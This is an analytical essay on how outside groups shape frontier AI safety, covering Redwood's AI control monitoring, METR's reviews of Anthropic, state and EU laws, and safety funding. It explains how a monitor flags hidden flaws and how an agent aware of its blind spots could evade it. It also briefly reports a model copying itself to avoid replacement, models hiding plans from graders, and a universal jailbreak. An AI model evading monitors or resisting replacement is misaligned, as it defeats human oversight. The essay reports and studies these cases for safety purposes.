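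Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) shows how fast a method from outside the labs can spread when its alignment tax is negative. It is much weaker evidence that such methods reduce catastrophic risk, because a model trained with DPO still learns whatever the raters prefer, including flattery.

A better test is a method that uses the lab's resources and doesn't improve the product. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, published one called AI control in December 2023. The aim is to use a model that may be trying to do harm in a way that keeps it from succeeding. In Redwood's experiment, GPT-4 wrote solutions to programming problems and sometimes tried to slip in a hidden flaw. The researchers had GPT-3.5, which they considered too weak to plot anything, rate how suspicious each solution looked. People then checked a few of the most suspicious ones.

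Some invented numbers show why this can work. Suppose a lab's agents make 10,000 changes to its code each day and staff have time to read 100. If staff choose at random, they have a 1% chance of catching any one harmful change, and an agent that needs five harmful changes will get all five through about 95% of the time. If staff instead read the 100 changes that a monitor rates most suspicious, and the monitor puts 70% of harmful changes in that group, all five get through only about 0.2% of the time, provided the monitor's mistakes are independent. But if the agent knows what the monitor tends to miss, it can write all five changes to take advantage of that, and the chance could be 30% or higher. Redwood therefore had people play the dangerous model and look for ways to beat the monitor.

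Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its August 2026 report. It argues that three measures would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about: automated monitoring of agents that staff use internally, restricted environments that keep agents away from sensitive systems, and classifiers that block actions. OpenAI also widened its internal monitoring in 2026, around the time of an outside test.

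It is hard to say how much of this Redwood caused. Any company with thousands of agents working on its code would want to watch them, if only to find bugs. Redwood's distinctive contribution was the practice of testing the safeguards against a model that is trying to get around them.

### People whom the labs hire

A method is easier to adopt when somebody who helped invent it works at the lab. Fabien Roger, who worked on Redwood's control experiment, later joined Anthropic and co-wrote its pilot sabotage report. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked in 2023 for help with the framing of RSPs, also co-wrote the report. Evan Hubinger, who reviewed it inside Anthropic, had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations.

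Training programmes try to produce more such people. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors, some of them at the labs, for several months of research. The idea is that a lab can ignore a paper more easily than a colleague who is able and willing to implement it.

This is probably the hardest channel to evaluate. A graduate of such a programme may spend a career making frontier models safer, or may fill a post that somebody almost as good would have taken. Skill at running experiments on language models also helps make them more capable. The number of graduates the labs hired doesn't show which of these happened, whereas the path from Redwood's experiment to Anthropic's report at least connects particular people with a particular practice.

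### What METR can see inside a lab

How much a third-party evaluator can conclude depends heavily on what the lab shows it.

Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. For ten business days, it could also query the model and see the model's reasoning. METR ran a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research. This was enough for what METR called a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary.

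METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in more depth. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), Anthropic shared drafts that included the parts it removed from the public version. In the next round, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, then a second version received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. An evaluator in this position is somewhat like a journal referee, but the lab can publish without its approval.

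In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That section covers the danger that Anthropic's own models act against the company or the public. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it has already found is unlikely to do much harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. It adds that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment.

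Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. They could read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but they did not have the wider access to company information that Anthropic later gave evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

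Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

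This is more worrying than the agreement about low risk suggests, because safety that depends on a model's limitations lasts only until a later model overcomes them. The review also gives a concrete reason to have evaluators, since the public report alone would have given readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

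The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider without access would have had little basis for questioning the company on this.

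Readers couldn't check most of the reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers would especially want to see the redacted evidence because METR said much of it was open to several interpretations. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, along with a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

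Cotra thinks evaluators should put more effort into producing evidence, because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. Other scientists should then be able to draw their own conclusions from the evidence without relying on METR's judgement. Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is friendly to the labs. That would partly answer critics such as Gyges, whose *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence for the job. But the more an evaluator sees inside a lab, the more of its evidence the lab will want to keep confidential.

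### Public scorecards

Scorecards don't require access to the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, first published its AI Safety Index in December 2024. The institute collected public information and companies' answers to a survey, then asked a panel of experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to grade each company on matters such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic came first with a C, and Meta came last with an F.

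Max Tegmark, the institute's president, hoped that companies would react like universities in a league table, which may dislike being ranked but still want to rise. He also thought low grades could help safety staff inside the labs. Colleagues may see these staff as a nuisance for slowing everything down, but that changes if they are the ones who can repair the company's reputation.

Over the year to December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from a C to a C+, OpenAI's from a D+ to a C+, and Google DeepMind's from a D+ to a C. The institute changed its indicators between editions, which may explain part of the rise.

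Meta's grade rose from F to D. Two months after the first index, Meta published its first framework for managing the risks of frontier models, the sort of document that earns credit in the index. In early 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the risk from agents that the companies use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The index may not have prompted the framework, though, because Meta had promised governments in May 2024, well before the index existed, that it would publish one by February 2025.

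In December 2025 the institute concluded that no company had a credible plan for keeping control of the highly advanced systems that several of them wanted to build. For the second edition in a row, no company scored above a D on that question. Companies improved their overall grades, but their scores on the part of the index that matters most for catastrophic risk hardly changed. A company can raise its average by publishing another policy, which is much easier than solving the control problem.

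### Do labs take only what is cheap or flattering?

Critics of this route suspect that labs adopt outside ideas only when the ideas save money or make the company look responsible. DPO fits this description, since it saved Meta compute. The history of RSPs fits it too. Anthropic kept publishing thresholds and writing reports, which costs a large company little, but gave up its unconditional promise to pause, which could have let competitors overtake it.

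Labs have sometimes accepted delays for the sake of safety, though. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2026 that they had slowed down reinforcement learning to improve safety, even though slowing a training run delays the product. However, this followed a series of incidents in which the labs' own models misbehaved, and those incidents may have persuaded the labs more than anything outsiders wrote. Outside work probably helped by giving the labs tested methods to use once they had decided to act.

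The charge that labs welcome only flattering results is easier to answer, at least for Anthropic. In May 2026, METR published two reviews of the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic report, one of the original text and one that accounted for planned revisions. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. Even the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic continued to work with METR and gave it more access five months later.

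Anthropic has also published embarrassing facts about itself, which a company that wanted only good publicity would have kept quiet. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary, lists several from the August document. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It also exposed models' written reasoning to grading many times, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is planning.

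Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which may be the easiest lab to influence. It employs people who helped develop the ideas, and it markets itself partly on safety. METR's influence there is a poor guide to the influence it could have at a company that doesn't want to hear from it. METR's pilot with four companies shows that other labs will take part in an assessment, but not that they would change an expensive decision because of one.

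OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the limits of outside influence on a launch. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. Its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours, meaning a technique that gets around the safeguards in general and not just for one request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not verify the final version. The outside test may well have made the model safer, but the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, and OpenAI did not have to wait for independent confirmation.

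## The case for working through regulators and the public

No law required OpenAI to wait for the AI Security Institute to confirm its fix before launching GPT-5.5. Outsiders who work through regulators and the public want laws that would require this kind of wait, because they doubt that a lab can adopt burdensome safeguards its rivals skip and still keep up. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't for much the same reason.

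In a hypothetical example, two labs compete for the same customers, and a safeguard would cost each of them $500 million. If only one lab uses it, that lab releases its models later and loses $2 billion of sales to the other. Each lab that uses the safeguard prevents $3 billion of expected damage from accidents, but most of that damage would fall on the public and only $300 million on the lab.

A lab makes $2.2 billion more by skipping the safeguard, whatever its rival does, so both skip it. If a law makes both use it, neither loses sales, each ends up $100 million better off, and the public avoids $4.8 billion of damage. Even the labs therefore have a selfish reason to want such a law. In ARIA's game, a lab that trusted its rival to be careful did best by being careful too. Here, a lab gains by skipping the safeguard even when it is certain its rival will use it, so somebody has to enforce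 the rule.

### How an outside idea becomes a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a document much like the responsible scaling policies that METR proposed two years earlier.

Regulation first needs a text that a court can apply, and outside organisations can help write it. In California they can sponsor a bill, which means that they help to draft it and campaign for it alongside the legislator who introduces it. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. A word like "unsafe" is too vague for a court to apply, so the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level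 help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

Legislators then need evidence that such things could happen. *SB 53* (2025), the analysis they received from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cited several experiments from outside the labs. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In a test by the evaluator Apollo Research, a model due for replacement copied itself to the computer meant for its successor. So an outside researcher's experiment can affect a lab through a legislature's staff even if nobody at the lab acts on it.

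Passing a bill also takes allies. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* mentions a letter of support from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, with Encode among the main organisers. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and this appealed to people who cared more about access to AI than about catastrophes. If the legislature pays for it, CalCompute could also help researchers outside the labs who are trying to build safer AI systems.

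After a bill passes, its effect depends on technical standards and enforcement. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice, so whoever writes those standards can change what the law means in practice without new legislation. To help the state find violations, the law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach.

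### What California gave up to get a law

SB 53 is much weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor and have a safety plan before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer.

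Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest would give people a "false sense of security". He also argued that rules should follow evidence about how AI systems were developing. But the best evidence of a catastrophic risk may come too late to be useful. Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and asked a group of academics and policy experts to propose a better approach. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It compared AI developers' private knowledge of risks with what tobacco companies had known about lung cancer.

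Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic had backed the bill, and Meta called it a step in a positive direction. The law requires large developers to publish a risk summary with each new frontier model and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't ban developers from releasing a dangerous model.

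Legislators made further concessions before passing SB 53. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final one doesn't. Developers also no longer have to report some incidents that haven't yet hurt anybody. If thieves copy a model's weights, for example, the developer has to report it only if someone is injured or killed as a result. This seems a poor choice for a law about catastrophes, because the state could help most before the thieves used the model. Developers do still have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

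The developer also chooses its own danger thresholds. If it makes an important change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab could therefore abandon a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, and comply with SB 53 by explaining why. But it can't quietly stop publishing a framework, or lie about whether it is following the one it has.

California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. The law sets up a way for the state to recognise organisations that assess AI systems, provided they have suitable expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. Another outside group, Fathom, sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The announcement from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark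 Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary, so the law makes credible auditors easier to find but doesn't require any lab to hire one.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with public support from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

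Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists what New York lost, including outside audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines. The amendment also replaced compute with revenue as the test for which developers have the most duties. A well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model but sells nothing could escape those duties, even though revenue has little to do with danger.

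New York improved on California in two ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers, who help pay for it. Its staff may eventually learn enough to question a lab's claims, which a state can't do just by collecting documents.

In May 2026 the Illinois Senate voted 52–5 for a similar bill that would require outside auditors. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had encouraged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard by copying other states. Complying with one set of rules costs companies less than complying with fifty. Copying can also spread both the provisions that outside groups win in one state and any loopholes in its law.

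### The European code and the postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting, with Bengio among the chairs, and about a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

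That chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to define risk levels, test their models against them, report serious incidents, and bring in outside evaluators. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Because of the second exception, how well the code works depends partly on the supply of organisations like METR.

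The rest of the Act shows that a duty can be delayed by a year or more after it becomes law. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, were due to face new duties from August 2026. More than 40 European chief executives had called for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start.

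The amendment matters less for frontier models than it may appear, because the duties in the code come from a different part of the Act. The amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. No outside safety group signed it. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

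The accord at first contained no dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so each company will choose its auditor before anyone has decided what the auditor should check. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline.

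Still, outsiders had argued for independent audits for years, and lost the requirement in both California and New York. If all six companies hire credible auditors, a voluntary agreement will have achieved what two state laws didn't. Much depends on whether the auditors can see internal evidence and publish unwelcome conclusions, as METR has been able to do to some extent at Anthropic.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, promises even less. Signatories support outside testing "where appropriate" and agree to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the declaration has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but two major labs, Google and Meta, did not, and neither did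 the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The declaration can't end a race between them, though shared warnings could still be useful among the companies that signed.

### What it costs to break the rules

In the example with two labs, a lab gained $2.2 billion by skipping the safeguard. A law would need an expected penalty of at least that much to remove the temptation, if money were all that mattered to the lab. Actual penalties vary enormously:

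| Instrument | Largest fine |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, or 30% for repeat offences |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| White House Accord | None |
| Paris Call | None |

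SB 53's largest fine is less than a two-thousandth of what the lab gained. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, which is at least the right order of magnitude. Even under SB 1047, the fine for a first offence involving a model trained with $500 million of compute would have been only $50 million, although a court order to stop could have cost the developer far more.

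The American laws therefore can't work mainly through fines. If they work, they do so by putting facts on record that customers, investors and later legislators can use. Large companies also usually try to obey the law, because breaking it damages their reputation and gives employees a reason to report them. These pressures may be enough to make a lab publish a risk report, but they seem unlikely to make it delay its best model for six months.

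### ControlAI's campaign for a ban

ControlAI wants rules that would force labs to stop. It explains the danger of superintelligence to the public, helps people write to their representatives, and briefs lawmakers. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. More than 125 lawmakers in Britain and 30 in Canada had backed its campaign.

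The meetings seem to matter much more than the emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to only 5 to 10 signatures. The campaign gained most of its other British supporters through roughly 160 meetings.

Supporters have used their positions to bring the issue into Parliament. Lord Fairfax opened a debate in the House of Lords in January 2026 by warning that companies were competing to develop superintelligence and that there might be only about five years left to protect people from it (Hansard, 2026). Another supporter proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. In Canada, ControlAI takes credit for a series of parliamentary hearings on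 AI risk, where witnesses included Connor Leahy, Andrea Miotti (ControlAI's founder) and Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute).

ControlAI then drafted a bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had joined its coalition, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders, and require the government to seek an international ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the human authorities in charge.

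That definition is hard to apply in advance. A developer can count the computing operations in a training run before it starts, but may not know whether a system could overpower a government until the system exists. The bill's powers to monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence are therefore probably more important than the ban. They are also harder to draft, because research that leads toward superintelligence may lead to a better medical assistant too.

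More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was considering narrower measures against national security risks. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and ControlAI's campaign had not produced a ban anywhere by early December 2026.

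ControlAI has so far won attention but no legislation. In May 2026, fewer than 50 of the 650 members of the British House of Commons supported it, and signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting against a large industry. But even a failed bill can leave a finished text and a group of politicians who understand it, and ControlAI's supporters could use both if an accident changed the government's mind.

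The campaign's links with Conjecture go beyond Leahy, the company's co-founder, because Miotti also worked on AI policy there before starting ControlAI.

### Too slow, too easy to reverse, and too national?

The RAISE Act takes effect nineteen months after the New York legislature first voted on it. Frontier labs can release several generations of models in that time, so a law may address dangers that are already outdated. One response is to put the details in standards that experts can update without a new vote. Another is to have bills ready for when politicians want to act. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a developer to shut down a dangerous model (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch'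 bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) objects to relying on this pattern and argues that governments should act before another warning shot. The objection is reasonable, since the next incident might be irreversible.

Laws can also be reversed. The Digital Omnibus delayed European duties just before they began, and Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* describes a draft federal bill that would restrict what American states can do about AI. But a legislature has to change a law in public, after opponents have had a chance to object, whereas a lab's leadership can rewrite its policy whenever it wants.

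Industry influence is a stronger objection. Companies have far more money for lobbying than safety groups do, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their audit requirements before they were finalized. Companies may also prefer a weak law to none, because it lets them say that the government already regulates them. Still, SB 53 requires even the companies that oppose it to publish their safety plans, whereas a lab's voluntary policy can't bind its competitors. Outsiders can also try to strengthen a law once it exists. The Illinois bill, for example, would add auditors to a framework borrowed from California and New York.

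The hardest problem is that the race is international. A British ban would bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could move the work elsewhere. California can do more because several leading labs have their headquarters there, and the EU can reach foreign companies that want European customers. None of these governments can stop a Chinese lab from training a model in China. ControlAI argues that national bans should lead to a treaty, which would need the United States to join.

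On 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). While this is American policy, a treaty that would stop the AI race is very unlikely. Outsiders can still try to influence state governments, Congress and the next administration, but such efforts are of little use to anyone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years.

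The administration may also change its position. When the companies signed the accord in September, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the companies have auditors and written controls by February 2027, Congress could make those existing practices mandatory. The companies could equally argue that voluntary audits have made a law unnecessary.

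## What each route costs

Drafting a bill or reviewing a lab's risk report takes little besides skilled people. Building a safer AI system also takes compute, which costs more for larger systems.

### What the builders have raised

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and about $30 million from donors including Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Bengio expected this to pay for about 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). That August, a Gates Foundation grant brought the total to more than $35 million (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). By the following April, LawZero had raised little more from philanthropy, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even hundreds of millions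 would be "peanuts" compared with the leading companies' money.

Governments then provided much larger sums. Canada signed a letter of intent in February 2026, when LawZero was hoping to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Some of it will pay for compute from two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C (Riehl, 2026, BetaKit). NVIDIA has also donated compute, but LawZero (2026) didn't say how much.

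In an open letter to frontier lab researchers that October, Bengio (2026) wrote that LawZero had "a plan to secure billions more".

The £59 million for ARIA's programme covers work ranging from mathematical research to cybersecurity demonstrations, and includes the £18 million it moved into tools. Conjecture has had much less, raising roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, according to a 2023 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum.

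### What the influencers spend

Influence work is cheaper partly because the labs supply the most expensive equipment. When METR tests a Claude model, Anthropic has already paid to train it. If each of the six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal tools costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, the team costs $2.4 million a year. METR's largest publicly announced award is probably the commitment of about $17 million that the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by TED, made in 2024.

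Briefing politicians can cost even less. If four people, each paid £100,000, spent a year on ControlAI's roughly 160 British meetings, each meeting would cost £2,500. The staffing and salary figures are invented. Advertising and drafting a bill would cost extra, but neither needs a data centre.

Political influence costs more when opponents are spending too. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new election fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta also spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though that covered all subjects, not just AI.

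Safety groups have had some rich allies too. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. That donation equaled more than half of what LawZero had raised from philanthropy by then.

| Organisation | Date | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 2022 | about $10m | Investment |
| LawZero | June 2025 | about $30m | Donations at launch |
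| LawZero | September 2026 | up to C$300m | Commitment from Canada and Germany |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 2026 | £59m | Backing for the whole programme |
| METR | October 2024 | about $17m | One philanthropic award |
| Public First Action | February 2026 | $20m | Anthropic's donation |
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | over $100m | Election fund at launch |
| Meta | 2025 | about $26m | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
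| Anthropic | 2026 to May 2029 | $1.25bn a month | One contract for compute |

Most of these are one-off sums, so the table can't show who spends most in a year. It does show that LawZero now has far more money than the other outside groups, but very little compared with a lab.

### Five days of compute

The last row is Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. The price comes from SpaceX's own prospectus, by way of CNBC and youraireference.pages.dev (2026). At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, LawZero's government money would last this long:

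Anthropic's payments: $1.25bn × 12 ÷ 365 ≈ $41.1m a day

LawZero's commitment: C$300m × 0.72 = $216m

$216m ÷ $41.1m ≈ 5.3 days

So the entire commitment would pay for just over five days of one contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic also has agreements with other data-centre owners. In April 2026, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to one of them, Amazon Web Services, according to anintent.pages.dev.

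*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over an assumed ten years, that would be about $219 million a day, and LawZero's money would last one day at that rate.

The comparison exaggerates LawZero's disadvantage in research, because Anthropic also needs compute to serve its customers and LawZero has none. But those customers are also why Anthropic can afford so much. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so revenue must have paid for most of what it had spent.

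A group building safer AI systems without a product to sell has to ask donors or governments for money that a lab gets from its customers. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although its costs rose faster and it made an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July.

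### What LawZero can afford

The theory was cheap to develop. Bengio worked on the mathematics with co-authors for about eight months, and LawZero's first donations could have paid for that work many times over.

Small models are affordable too. A common rule of thumb for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 operations. Suppose a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. The run takes about 42,000 chip-hours and costs roughly $104,000. LawZero could do a hundred such runs for about $10 million.

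Adapting an existing open-weight model produces a more capable model for the same money, because somebody else has already paid for the pre-training. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes as many operations as training a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. This is presumably how LawZero can offer a capable guardrail soon. Such a guardrail is well within its budget, though whoever runs it will have to pay for the checks it performs.

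Bengio wants to use both kinds of model as demonstrations. LawZero would compare a small Scientist AI with an open-weight model of the same size, trained on the same data. It would also measure how a larger model's tendency to deceive changes as fine-tuning continues, and whether the model gets less capable. But LawZero has found that most open-weight models score lower on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. It therefore needs another way to tell whether its own method makes a model less capable.

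The rule of thumb also leaves out the cost of turning training text into records of who said what, which LawZero has to do but developers of ordinary language models don't. If another model did this for $0.50 per million tokens, rewriting a trillion tokens would cost $500,000, nearly five times as much as training the small model. Rewriting would be a smaller share of the total cost for a larger model, because doubling the number of parameters doubles the cost of training on the same text but doesn't change the cost of rewriting it.

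Computing the Explainer's hypotheses during training could be a bigger problem, because that cost would grow with the model. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Bengio thinks a Scientist AI need not cost more than a normal model. LawZero hasn't published a measurement of this. If its method needed ten times as much compute, the small model would still cost only about $1 million, but a frontier lab would have a very good reason to refuse to use it. An experiment with small models could give a first estimate of this part of the alignment tax before anybody risked a billion dollars.

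### Why a frontier model is out of reach

A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's vetoed SB 1047 would have started to apply, costs about $174 million on the same chips at the same price. LawZero could just about pay for one with four-fifths of its government money, but it wouldn't have enough of that money left to try again if the run failed.

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2024 bill, and a run ten times as large would cost about $1.7 billion. This difference in scale may explain why the *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Bengio says a full-scale Scientist AI would need billions. The calculated cost of each run excludes salaries, post-training and failed experiments. A lab also has to repeat the whole process for its next model, as would a builder who wanted to stay competitive.

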